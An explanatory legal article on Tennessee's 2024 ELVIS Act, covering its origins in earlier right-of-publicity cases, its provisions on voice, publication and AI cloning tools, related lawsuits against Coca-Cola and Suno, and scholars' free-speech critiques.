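# Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024: passage, provisions and legal critiques

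## What is the ELVIS Act, and how did it become law?

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act (the ELVIS Act) is a Tennessee statute that gives every individual a property right in the use of their own voice. Governor Bill Lee signed it on March 21, 2024, and it took effect on July 1. It renamed and amended the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984 (the 1984 Act), which already protected names, photographs and likenesses. The enacted text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. People can sue over unauthorized advertising, the knowing publication of their voice or likeness, and the distribution of some cloning tools. Artificial intelligence (AI) that sings in the voices of living artists prompted the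 act, although most of its legal material is much older.

### The right of publicity and the imitated voice

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control certain uses, traditionally commercial ones, of their name, image and other marks of identity. In *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner*, Sheffner (2024) gave a US Senate subcommittee the standard examples: a billboard, a television advertisement, a coffee mug or a cereal box that carries someone's likeness without permission. Sheffner is a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the film studios' trade group. The right comes from state law. In *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis*, Sheffner (2024) wrote that about half the states have statutes on it, and nearly all the others recognize something similar through common law, the rules judges develop case by case. New York passed its statute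 in 1903, after a company used a woman's picture to advertise flour.

Voices fit this scheme awkwardly, because one singer can imitate another. The best-known case, *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*, began in 1985, when Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials (Noonan, 1988). The agency obtained copyright permission for a song that Bette Midler had recorded in 1972 and asked her to perform it. Midler replied that she did not do commercials. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers, and company officials later conceded that they had told Hedwig to imitate Midler (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

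The trial judge likened Ford's behavior to that of "the average thief" but found no legal principle against it, and ruled for Ford without a trial. California had a statute that protected voices, but it did not help Midler because the voice in the commercial was not hers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Speaker Must Be a Voice, Not an Echo* explained. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in 1988 and found a remedy in the common law. Judge John Noonan wrote that to impersonate a singer's voice "is to pirate her identity", a line that Fowler and Fowler (2025) quote in their defense of the Tennessee law, *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections*. The court declined to rule that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful.

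So a statute could list "voice" and still not cover a soundalike. Midler won her case over a car commercial, so it left open what a singer could do about an imitation released simply as a song.

### The Presley estate and the 1984 Act

Tennessee's version of the right grew out of a dispute over Elvis Presley, who died in 1977. The Memphis Development Foundation sold pewter statuettes of Presley without permission from the company that held the exclusive license, and the resulting case concerned whether his right of publicity survived his death. A federal trial court held that it had passed to his estate. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Tennessee, disagreed. According to Fowler and Fowler, the judges saw no clear answer to how long an inherited right should last or whether heirs should pay tax on it. A defamation claim ends when the person defamed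 dies, and the judges saw no reason to treat publicity differently. They also said that fame is often "fortuitous and fleeting", and doubted that a right for heirs would lead to more or better creative work.

The Presley estate then pressed for legislation, and commentators called the result the "Elvis law", according to Rowe in *The Wonder of Two*. The 1984 Act gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, which they could license or leave to heirs. The right lasted for ten years after death, and then continued until the heirs had gone two years without using it commercially.

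Although Tennessee's 1984 statute owed its existence to a singer, it did not mention voice. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, Jennifer Rothman (2024), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called this surprising in a state with so large a recording industry. Her marked-up copy of the statute, Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), shows another limit. The 1984 text covered only the use of a person's identity "as an item of commerce" to advertise or sell products and services, or to raise funds, so it did not apply to a recording that advertised nothing.

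How much this mattered is debatable. Imitating a singer's voice in advertising already carried legal risk, as Midler's win had shown. Fowler and Fowler, one of whom is a lawyer for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, therefore go too far when they write that without new legislation anyone could imitate a famous singer's voice in a new work with no legal repercussions. In Tennessee, a state appeals court held in 1987, in another Presley case, that the right of publicity also exists in common law and passes to heirs. Rothman thinks this common-law right probably already covered voices, but notes that whether it survives alongside the statute is an open question. Even if Rothman is right, a singer suing in 2023 would have had to rely on an unsettled rule.

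### Voice clones and the fake Drake song

A voice clone is synthetic speech or singing that AI makes to sound like a particular person. Typically, a developer trains a model on recordings of the person, and the model then generates new words in that voice or converts someone else's singing into it. In April 2023, an anonymous TikTok user known as Ghostwriter used this technique to release "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that appeared to feature Drake and The Weeknd, though neither had sung on it. Universal Music Group, which owns the artists' label, invoked copyright to get TikTok, Spotify and YouTube to remove the song, according to Michigan Public's *Tennessee becomes the first state to protect musicians and other artists* (2024).

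Copyright was poorly suited to stopping voice cloning. It protects compositions and recordings, not the sound of a singer's voice, and a new song in a cloned voice may copy neither. Radio X's *Tennessee Adopts ELVIS Act, Protecting Artists' Voices From AI Impersonation* (2024) notes that Tennessee's 1984 Act was no better suited, because an AI performance is not an advertisement. Some musicians welcomed the technology. The singer Grimes invited people to make songs with an AI version of her voice and offered to split the royalties equally. But cloning without consent alarmed the record companies, and they began to ask for a right in the voice itself.

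### The music industry's campaign

Governor Lee announced the bill on January 10, 2024, at a historic Nashville recording studio. Its name referred to the 1984 Act, which Lee said the state had passed partly because of "the robbing of the Elvis identity", as quoted in WPLN's *Tennessee proposal aims to protect musicians from AI voice impersonation*. Lee's case for the bill was partly economic. The Tennessee Office of the Governor's *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024) credits music with more than 61,617 jobs in the state and $5.8 billion of its economic output. The announcement did not estimate the financial losses caused by AI voice clones.

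House Majority Leader William Lamberth and Senate Majority Leader Jack Johnson sponsored the bill as HB 2091 and SB 2096. The House bill was filed on January 24, according to the legislature's data collected in Open States' *HB 2091* (2024), though supporters often give January 10 as the date of introduction.

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, campaigned for the bill with the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, and the Nashville Songwriters Association International (NSAI). All three belonged to the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 organizations that lobbies on AI and the arts. By the Recording Academy's count, nearly 60 music advocates met legislators at the Capitol on February 27, the day commerce committees in both chambers unanimously approved the bill.

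Performers based their arguments mostly on consent and livelihood. NSAI's *Landmark ELVIS Act Builds Momentum in Tennessee House* (2024) reproduces the songwriter Jamie Moore's February 13 testimony to a House subcommittee, in which he said, "When a machine can take my lived experience in seconds, that is wrong." The actor and singer Chrissy Metz said a single deepfake could tear down a reputation "in a moment". At the later hearings, the singer Natalie Grant, a mother of three daughters, looked beyond celebrities and said "this is a human problem that affects us all". The worship musician Matt Maher described a voice as part of what a divine creator had made unique in each person. The Gospel Music Association's *Natalie Grant and Matt Maher Address Tennessee House of Representatives* (2024) includes both statements, along with one from Moiya McTier of the Human Artistry Campaign, who said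 the bill would allow "responsible AI technology to thrive".

Music publishers also backed the bill. In a February speech, David Israelite, chief executive of the National Music Publishers' Association, said publishers were "100% supportive" of the record labels' push for a federal right of publicity. He said it had little chance, because film and television companies did not want one and their industry was bigger than music.

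### What the film industry wanted, and what it got

The MPA opposed the Tennessee bill for the same reason. Film and television representatives told legislators that seeking permission for every real person they portrayed would be an undue burden on studios, according to Bailey, Pinkins and Pratt (2024), lawyers at Holland & Knight, in *First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Addresses Deep Fakes and Voice Clones*. Sheffner told a Nashville television station that the bill would "absolutely chill" films and shows based on real people and events, a remark Al-Sibai repeated in *Experts Slam Tennessee's New Law Banning AI Impersonations*. Four days before the House vote, RealClearPolicy's opinion article *ELVIS Act Needs to Be 'Returned to Sender'* (2024) gave the examples of a documentary maker needing permission from Jeffrey Epstein's estate and a *Forrest Gump* without its historical figures.

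Studios usually avoid this problem through an expressive-works exemption, a clause that excludes works such as films, books and songs from a right-of-publicity statute. The exemption gives them certainty before they spend money. Without one, a producer can still win under the First Amendment, but slowly. Sheffner cites a convicted murderer who sued over a television docudrama and lost only after eight years in the New York courts. The RIAA's Jessie Richard opposed any such clause at the February 13 hearing, saying that opponents who sought "categorical exemptions" wanted to use people's voices and likenesses in ways the First Amendment does not protect.

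The enacted text differs materially from the bill as filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2091* (2024), so Bailey and colleagues are wrong to report that the bill passed "without material amendment".

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt uses | News, public affairs and sports | Adds comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; portrayals of real people in audiovisual works; fleeting or incidental uses; advertisements for exempt works |
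| Condition on the exemptions | Only so far as the First Amendment protects the use | The same |
| Cloning tools | Tools whose main purpose or function is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization | Only tools aimed at a "particular, identifiable" individual, and only if the distributor knows there was no authorization |
| Publishing a voice or likeness | Liability for knowing, unauthorized publication | The same |

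The bill history does not record who asked for these changes, but the new exemption for audiovisual works matches the studios' complaint so closely that their lobbying very probably contributed to it. Rothman singled out the exemption as important to the film industry. It protects the portrayal of a person as themselves, unless the work is meant to pass, and does pass, for an authentic recording in which that person took part. The Epstein documentary and *Forrest Gump* both look much safer under that wording. The record companies gave up little. Under copyright law, an audiovisual work must have images, so the exemption does not cover a cloned song released as audio alone.

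The studios did not get the certainty they wanted, though, because every exemption applies only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. A producer sued in Tennessee may still have to argue the constitutional question in court. Legal scholars have since made this condition one of their main complaints, but the RIAA saw it as a selling point. At the signing, its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, praised the bill for its guidance on protected speech and said "if it's protected by the First Amendment, that's fine", according to The Daily Wire's *Country Music Stars Celebrate New Tennessee Law Protecting Against AI*.

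### Passage and signing

On March 4 the House adopted its amendment and passed the bill 93–0. On March 7 the Senate took up the House bill in place of its own, withdrew a separate amendment and passed the bill 30–0. Open States lists the same vote counts that the bill's supporters published.

On March 12, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, sent Lee a last objection, the letter *HB 2091* (2024), and asked him to veto the bill. The CCIA welcomed the added exemptions and the narrower wording on tools, but warned that the publication clause was still broad enough to allow lawsuits against tribute bands.

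Lee signed the bill on March 21 at Robert's Western World, a honky-tonk on Nashville's Lower Broadway, with the country stars Luke Bryan and Chris Janson beside him. Bryan told the crowd that the law showed newcomers to Nashville "that our state protects what we work so hard for", according to RIAA's *ELVIS Act Becomes Law as Tennessee Leads the Nation* (2024). The Tennessee Office of the Governor's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024) describes the Act as the first law of its kind. That is fair if it means the first statute written to protect musicians from AI imitation, but New York in 2020 and Louisiana in 2022 had already legislated on the use in creative works of digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. Answering the Senate's questions in May 2024, six weeks before the Tennessee law took effect, Sheffner said the MPA knew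 of no case brought under the New York or Louisiana law.

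## What does the Act forbid, and who can be sued?

Liability under the ELVIS Act depends on whose voice a sound resembles and what someone does with it. The Act never mentions artificial intelligence, and a human impressionist can break the law while an AI developer complies with it. All three provisions that allow lawsuits are in one section of the state code. Counsel Stack's *§ 47-25-1105* (2026) lists no amendment to that section since the Act took effect.

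### The definition of voice

The Act defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable" as one person's, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Midler's claim would therefore not have failed under the Act merely because the voice in Ford's commercial was not hers. The Act does not define "simulation", but the word's ordinary meaning covers human impressions as well as voice clones.

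"Readily identifiable" is harder to apply, because the Act does not specify who has to recognize the voice. With a famous singer, a jury can consider what ordinary listeners would think. But if pupils clone their teacher's voice, only people who know the teacher will recognize it. The Act protects "every individual", so the teacher has a right too, but a court would have to decide whose recognition counts. The definition also does not require intent to imitate. A singer who happens to sound like Johnny Cash could fall within it if listeners mistake the voice for Cash's.

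The Act protects voices more broadly than faces. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes to the old statute, shows that legislators kept the 1984 definition of "likeness" as "the use of an image of an individual for commercial purposes". The new definition of voice does not mention commercial purposes. A person who posts a cloned voice for fun is therefore more exposed to liability than one who posts a fake picture, even though the provision on publishing covers both voice and likeness.

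### Advertising and publication

Tennessee Code's *Tenn. Code § 47-25-1105* sets out the three grounds for a lawsuit:

| | Forbidden act | What the defendant must know | Commercial purpose needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising provision, (a)(1) | Using a name, photograph, voice or likeness, without consent, to advertise, sell or raise funds | The use must be "knowing" | Yes, or fundraising |
| Publication provision, (a)(2) | Making a voice or likeness available to the public | That the person did not authorize the use | No |
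| Tool provision, (a)(3) | Distributing technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness | That the person did not authorize making the photograph, voice or likeness available | No |

The advertising provision is the closest to the 1984 Act and the only one that protects names. Besides companies, the Act's definition of a "person" who can be liable includes charities, religious institutions and political parties, so a party that used an imitation of a singer's voice to ask for donations could be sued under this provision. A podcast that imitates a singer does not become an advertisement merely because it has a sponsor. The test under *Tenn. Code § 47-25-1107* is whether the imitation was "so directly connected" with the sponsorship or paid advertising as to amount to advertising.

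The word "knowingly" in the advertising provision is ambiguous, because a company that wrongly believes it has bought a license still knows that it is using the voice. The other two provisions expressly require knowledge that the use was unauthorized, which suggests that this one does not. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry someone else's advertisement have more protection. Before 2024 they were liable only if they knew the use was unauthorized. The Act extended their liability to cases where they "reasonably should have known".

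The Act's main innovation is its publication provision, which applies to anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize the use. It would cover "Heart on My Sleeve", the fake Drake song, even if Ghostwriter had given the song away. The law firm Phelps Dunbar also reads the Act as potentially reaching non-commercial uses. Another amendment makes it clearer that Ghostwriter could be sued, by adding "individual" to the start of the definition of "person", which previously began with firms and associations.

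Under this provision, a person who makes a clone or listens to one is liable only if they also publish it. Someone who clones Drake's voice at home and plays the result to nobody is not liable. A radio station or streaming service can be liable for a clone that somebody else made, but only if it knew that the singer had not authorized the use. A letter from the singer could give it that knowledge. The Act sets no procedure for such letters and no deadline for taking a song down.

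### Which cloning tools the Act covers

Suppose a developer trains a model on Drake's recordings to convert anyone's singing into Drake's voice, and posts the file online for free under his name. The tool provision fits this case almost exactly. The model's only function is to produce one identifiable person's voice, and the developer knows that Drake has not agreed. The provision doesn't require the developer to have earned money or released a song. It may not matter whether the model was public, because the words "to the public" appear in the publication provision but not in the tool provision.

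A general music generator, by contrast, turns a user's description or lyrics into a song with instruments and vocals. It may be able to imitate Drake, but it can also produce country duets, advertising jingles and voices that belong to no real person. On an ordinary reading, its primary function is to make music. Suno, one of the best-known services, has long described itself that way. When record companies sued it over copyright in 2024, its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told AP that the technology was "designed to generate completely new outputs" (*Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*, 2024).

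The word "primary" therefore does most to protect general generators. The Act gives no test for deciding which purpose or function is primary. A court could look at how the developer advertises the product, what share of its output imitates real people, or what users mostly ask for, and these could give different answers. The phrase "purpose or function" makes evasion harder because a product's function can count even if the developer sincerely intended something else. If a model sold as a "deep country baritone" sings only in Cash's voice, its function could bring it within the Act whatever its label.

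The phrase "particular, identifiable individual" matters most for products between these two. Some apps clone any voice from a short sample the user uploads. Their primary function is voice cloning, but not the cloning of any one person. The bill as filed would have covered many more of these products, and the legislators' decision to narrow it is good evidence that they meant to exclude general-purpose cloning tools. A website that offers five hundred celebrity voices is a closer case. Its owner could argue that the site is not aimed at any particular person, while a singer could answer that each of the five hundred models is a separate tool. The singer has the better argument, since the provision covers any "algorithm" or "software", not only whole products.

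No provision of the ELVIS Act deals with training AI models. A developer who trains a model on a singer's recordings without permission may face a copyright claim, but the Act applies only once someone uses the voice in advertising, publishes it or distributes a tool the Act covers. A toolmaker outside the tool provision may still be liable for publishing the songs its tool produces.

### Who may sue

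An individual can sue, and after they die, their heirs or anyone else who has acquired the rights can sue. The Act does not require the individual to be a celebrity or to live in Tennessee. Because the rights are property, people can also sell or license them while they are alive.

The Act added record companies to this list. Under *Tenn. Code § 47-25-1106*, a company can sue if it has a contract for someone's "exclusive personal services as a recording artist", or an exclusive license to distribute recordings of the person's performances. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that the company need not hold the artist's publicity rights. In Tennessee, a label in Universal's position over the fake Drake song could now sue over the voice instead of relying on copyright.

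The Act does not require the label to get the artist's agreement before suing. But the artist can still prevent liability under the publication and tool provisions by authorizing a use, because those provisions depend on what "the individual" authorized. If a singer invites the public to use her voice, as Grimes did, her label should have no claim under the Act against those who accept, though it might have one against her for breach of contract. The Act is less clear about how any money is divided. Its damages section entitles "an individual" to recover damages and does not specify what a label receives when it brings the case.

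### How long the right lasts after death

The Act kept the term set in 1984, under which the right lasts for ten years after death and then until someone proves two years without commercial use. Elvis Presley died in August 1977, so his first ten years ended in August 1987. His right could have ended in August 1989 at the earliest, and only if his estate had stopped licensing him altogether.

The 2024 Act made losing the right even less likely for anyone who left recordings. "Use" now includes "the commercial availability of a sound recording or audiovisual work" in which the person's voice or other identity is readily identifiable. The heirs need not be the sellers, so an album in a record company's catalog should be enough. Presley's records are still on sale, and his right continues as long as they are. Keeping an old album on a streaming service costs very little, so the protection of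 a recorded voice is perpetual for most practical purposes. The right could still end twelve years after death for an ordinary person who left no recordings and whose heirs never licensed anything.

Tennessee's statute did not protect voices until July 2024, decades after Presley's initial ten-year term of protection after death had ended. The Act has no special rule for people who were already dead by then, but it defines an individual as a "human being, living or dead", which favors their estates.

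### Remedies and criminal penalties

A court can order a defendant to stop and can seize or destroy the offending material and the equipment used to make it. The person whose rights the defendant infringed can recover actual damages, plus any of the defendant's profits not already counted in those damages. Only members of the armed forces can recover three times that amount and their attorney fees.

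The Act sets no minimum award. Its remedies section mentions "statutory damages", fixed sums that a plaintiff can claim without proving a loss, but never provides for any. Cash's estate and the teacher whose pupils cloned her voice have the same right under the Act, but the estate can show what companies pay to license his voice. The teacher has probably lost no income, her pupils have probably made none, and she would have to pay her own lawyer. An order to remove the recording may be the only remedy of any value to her.

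Violations can also be crimes. The code makes "unauthorized use as defined in subsection (a)" a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to eleven months and twenty-nine days of imprisonment, according to the law-firm site Alston Privacy. Subsection (a) contains all three provisions, so the simplest reading is that violating any of them is a crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit. This is less clear for the tool provision, because the crime is unauthorized "use", the term from the 1984 Act, and people who distribute software may never use anyone's voice themselves. Courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor, so a toolmaker facing prosecution would likely raise this point.

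### Platforms and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents people from suing online platforms over material that others post. It has an exception for "intellectual property" law, but federal courts disagree about whether this includes state laws on the right of publicity. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property, so a platform there can use Section 230 to defeat a state publicity claim. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit allowed a newscaster to pursue a Pennsylvania publicity claim after her photograph appeared in online advertisements without her consent.

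Neither ruling binds the federal courts in Tennessee, which are in the Sixth Circuit. The ELVIS Act describes its rights as "property rights", which would help a singer who asked those courts to follow *Hepp*. Whichever view prevails, Section 230 protects a platform only for content that someone else provided. YouTube can invoke it for a cloned song that a user uploads, but a company whose own model generated the song has a much weaker claim to protection.

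### Cash's trust against Coca-Cola

In August 2025 Coca-Cola began airing "Go the Distance", a commercial about college football fans. That November, the John R. Cash Revocable Trust, which controls Johnny Cash's publicity rights, sued the company in a Nashville federal court. The trust alleged that Coca-Cola's advertising agency had hired a singer from a Cash tribute show to make the commercial sound "as close as possible" to Cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). No AI was involved. The trust also alleged that Coca-Cola never asked for a license and that the commercial had confused some consumers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*. It sued under the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's consumer protection law and the federal Lanham Act, which covers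 trademarks and false endorsements.

In its answer, filed on May 8, the Coca-Cola Company (2026) admitted that the commercial had run on ten television channels and that the singer was not Cash, but denied liability on every claim. Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit* lists the company's defenses, including the First Amendment, preemption by federal law and the argument that the trust lacked standing, meaning it was not entitled to sue over these rights.

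The facts fit the advertising provision well. The voice appeared in an advertisement, and the admission that it was not Cash's does not help Coca-Cola, because the definition includes simulations. The main dispute was whether the voice was "readily identifiable" as Cash's or just a low male voice in a similar style. Hiring a tribute singer would not settle that by itself, since the definition depends on the sound and not on anyone's intentions. But it would make it hard for Coca-Cola to argue that any use of Cash's voice was unknowing.

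The two sides agreed in early December 2026 to end the lawsuit, so no jury will answer the question in this case. Callahan (2026) reported the agreement in *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit*, though there was no verdict, despite the headline.

### Presley's rights holders against Suno

The other lawsuit involves the technology that prompted the Act. On November 6, 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno in federal court in Northern California. They allege that Suno violated the ELVIS Act and Tennessee's common-law right of publicity, and infringed the copyrights in 859 works (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). Their evidence includes nearly 50 recordings. They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in Suno's training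 data.

Suno responded that it does "not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs" and screens uploaded audio and lyrics for misuse, according to Henderson (2026), *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. The complaint calls Suno's claim to block names plainly false and alleges that, as recently as October, including Presley's name in the lyrics was enough to produce a song in his voice, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *엘비스 측 "수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위"…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다*.

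The plaintiffs appear to invoke all three provisions, according to *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis credited to ChatGPT-6 and so weaker evidence than the complaint itself. If it is accurate, the tool provision is probably the plaintiffs' weakest ground. Fifty recordings can prove that Suno is able to produce Presley's voice, but not that this is its primary purpose. The plaintiffs might argue more narrowly that Suno's "Create" feature becomes a Presley tool whenever someone enters his name, but that reading would give the word "primary" almost no effect.

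The advertising provision is also a poor fit unless the plaintiffs can show that Suno used Presley's voice to advertise its service, which is different from charging for a product that can imitate him.

The plaintiffs' publication claim looks more promising. If the recordings do sound like Presley, each contains his "voice" as the Act defines it, even though a model generated it from scratch. Suno could reply that sending a song to the one user who requested it does not make it available "to the public", but that reply would be weaker for any song that Suno also let other people hear. The plaintiffs must also prove knowledge, and Suno's filters could help either side. They are evidence that Suno tried to prevent imitations and may not have known about the ones that got through. But because the filters block artists' names, Suno can hardly argue that it thought the artists had given permission.

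## Does the Act restrict too much speech?

The publication provision gives Presley's rights holders their best claim against Suno, but it also worries legal scholars more than any other part of the Act. A plaintiff who uses it does not have to show advertising, profit or deception. Read literally, it lets people sue over almost any unapproved public use of their voice, including in journalism and entertainment that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech normally protects.

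### The critics' objections

Rothman set out her objections three days before Governor Lee signed the bill. She wrote that the publication provision makes no distinction by context, so it seems to cover news reports, documentaries, films and books. It is also not limited to companies, so ordinary people who share recordings online could be liable. She thought the knowledge requirement might prevent the most extreme results, but warned that courts might presume knowledge in some situations.

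The knowledge requirement protects most speakers only weakly. It helps people who make a mistake, such as a fan who reposts a clone believing it is real, but not a reporter who airs a senator's leaked phone call, because the reporter knows the senator did not agree to it.

Rothman also saw problems for people who seek permission. Liability for publication depends on what the individual authorized, so a filmmaker could buy a license from a company that holds a living singer's rights and still lack the singer's required consent. Rothman called such overlapping claims an "identity thicket".

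The technology industry's objections were less uniform. The CCIA asked for a veto. NetChoice, another trade association, opposed a similar bill in Kentucky but urged legislators there to "look to the example set by Tennessee", in testimony that Fowler and Fowler cite. NetChoice evidently thought Tennessee's text was less harmful than Kentucky's.

### The tribute singer and the unflattering photograph

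Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said the Act is so broad that even a tribute singer, or someone who sends a friend an unflattering photograph, could be sued. The wording of the publication provision supports his first example but not his second.

The provision applies to "an individual's voice or likeness" and, unlike the other two provisions, does not list photographs separately. Even if a court treated a photograph as a kind of likeness, the Act's definition of likeness covers only commercial uses of an image, and the sender is selling nothing. One friend is also not "the public". The provision's list of verbs ends with "otherwise makes available to the public", and "otherwise" implies that the earlier verbs also describe ways of reaching the public. A plaintiff might still argue that "to the public" belongs only to the last item, so that it is enough to "transmit"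 a picture to anyone.

The Act would apply if the sender instead posted an embarrassing voicemail on a public page, because its definition of voice includes real voices, the Act isn't limited to commercial uses, and the sender knows that the speaker never agreed. Fishman's concern is therefore justified, but a voicemail would have been a better example.

Tribute singers are at greater risk under the Act. The singer in Coca-Cola's commercial was Shawn Barker, a Johnny Cash tribute performer, according to GW Law, a collection of music cases at George Washington University. That dispute was about advertising, but a tribute performer might also sing Cash's songs at a Nashville club without permission from Cash's trust. The audience would be the public, "performs" is one of the Act's listed verbs, and the performer would know that the trust had not agreed.

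The performer could still argue that the Act does not cover live singing. It defines a voice as "a sound in a medium", which suggests a recording or broadcast more than a person singing in a room, although the verb "performs" suggests that live singing is covered. The performer could also argue that a voice is not "attributable" to Cash when everyone in the club knows who is singing. This second argument is decent for a live show but poor for an audio clip posted without explanation.

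### Five exemptions and one condition

Tribute singing is not on the Act's list of exempt uses. The enacted text, *Public Chapter No. 588*, has five exemptions:

| Exempt use | An example |
|---|---|
| News, public affairs and sports broadcasts or accounts | A radio report that plays a senator's leaked call |
| Comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody | A comedian's impression of a governor |
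| Portraying a person as themselves in an audiovisual work, unless it is meant to pass, and does pass, as an authentic recording in which they took part | An actor playing Cash in a film |
| Fleeting or incidental uses | A Presley record audible in the background of a home video |
| Advertisements for works that the other exemptions cover | A trailer for the Cash film |

The exemption for portrayals requires images, so it would not cover a radio play made from the script of the Cash film, even if the same actor did the same voice. The producer would have to present the play as comment or scholarship, or rely directly on the Constitution.

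All five exemptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". Rothman objects that this leaves speakers without a safe harbor, a rule that lets them know in advance that a planned use is lawful. The 1984 Act had one. It treated any use in connection with news, public affairs or sports as fair, so a broadcaster's lawyer only had to check that an item was news. Under the 2024 Act, the lawyer must also predict how a court would apply the First Amendment. Speakers also need the exemption more now, because Tennessee expanded liability beyond the 1984 Act, which covered little besides advertising and sales.

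Other lawyers think the condition writes free-speech protection into the statute. Fowler and Fowler, for instance, treat the First Amendment as central to the Act and read the exemptions as requiring courts to examine the whole work and decide whether the Constitution protects it.

Under this reading, the list gives speakers no extra protection, because the Constitution already overrides state law and a use is exempt only where the First Amendment protects it anyway. Judges try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless, so a court might presume that the listed uses are protected unless the plaintiff shows otherwise. That presumption would help a satirist get a weak case dismissed early. However, the wording fits Rothman's interpretation better, and a cautious publisher would have to plan for it.

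A Tennessee station that aired the senator's leaked call would very likely win in court under *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court ruled for a radio host who had broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call about a dispute over teachers' pay. But the station would have to make a First Amendment argument, whereas under the 1984 Act it could have relied on the statute.

### The defenders' reply

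Fowler and Fowler call the Act "a gold standard for AI protections" and defend the flexibility that Rothman dislikes. They accept that fixed exemptions are easy to apply, but argue that case-by-case balancing lets a court consider the performer's interest as well as the speaker's. They quote Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the national executive director of SAG-AFTRA, who told a Senate subcommittee that lawmakers should avoid broad categorical exemptions while the technology is changing so quickly. The technology can now make a realistic copy of someone's voice from a few seconds of audio.

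The Act refers courts to the First Amendment but does not contain a balancing test. Fowler and Fowler expect the benefits and drawbacks of this approach to become clear only through litigation.

Fowler and Fowler's argument about harm is stronger. A producer who wants to use a famous recording in a film needs one license for the song and another for the recording. Producers who cannot afford the recording already hire an unknown singer to perform the song. Fowler and Fowler point out that a producer could instead use AI to make a version indistinguishable from the original and pay nothing for the recording. Copyright law would give the original singer no remedy.

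Crabtree-Ireland's experience shows that the harm extends beyond singers. After the 2023 actors' strike, someone posted a deepfake video in which he appeared to make false statements about the union's new contract and urge members to vote against it. He told Congress that the video misled tens of thousands of people and that he had no federal right to have it removed. Tennessee's 1984 Act would not have covered such a video, because it didn't advertise anything.

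The best precedent for the Act's defenders is *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court's only decision on the right of publicity. After a television station showed a human cannonball's entire fifteen-second act on the news, the Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a state from making the station pay. A cloned album that competes with a singer's own records is a similar taking, but a leaked call or voicemail is not. Tennessee could have dealt with clones and deepfakes by limiting the publication provision to realistic digital replicas.

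### Challenging the whole law

Anyone sued under the Act can argue that the First Amendment protects their particular use. If the court agrees, that defendant wins, but the Act remains in force for everyone else. Coca-Cola raised this defense, among others, in the Cash suit.

In a facial challenge, someone asks a court to strike down a law, or part of it, altogether. Usually the challenger must show that the law has no valid applications, or hardly any. Under the overbreadth doctrine described in *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), a challenger in a free-speech case need only show that the law restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. The challenger may rely on the law's effects on other speakers, because people who fear a lawsuit often stay silent and never bring the issue to court.

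Supreme Court decisions since then could help either side in Tennessee. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because it could apply to hunting videos, and refused to rely on the government's promise to prosecute only extreme cases. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it narrowly, as a ban on soliciting or assisting specific crimes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court told lower courts to determine everything a law covers before weighing its unconstitutional applications against the rest.

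A challenge to the whole ELVIS Act would probably fail because the overbreadth doctrine does not extend to commercial advertising, the main subject of the advertising provision. A challenge to the publication provision alone is more likely to succeed. Tennessee would point to the provision's legitimate uses against deceptive clones, and to the First Amendment condition, which makes it hard to argue that the Act bans protected news reporting. But the condition applies only to the five listed uses, so the challenger could concentrate on protected speech outside the list, such as tribute concerts, some radio plays and many everyday recordings. The result would depend on whether a court considered that speech substantial compared with the cloning that the state may forbid.

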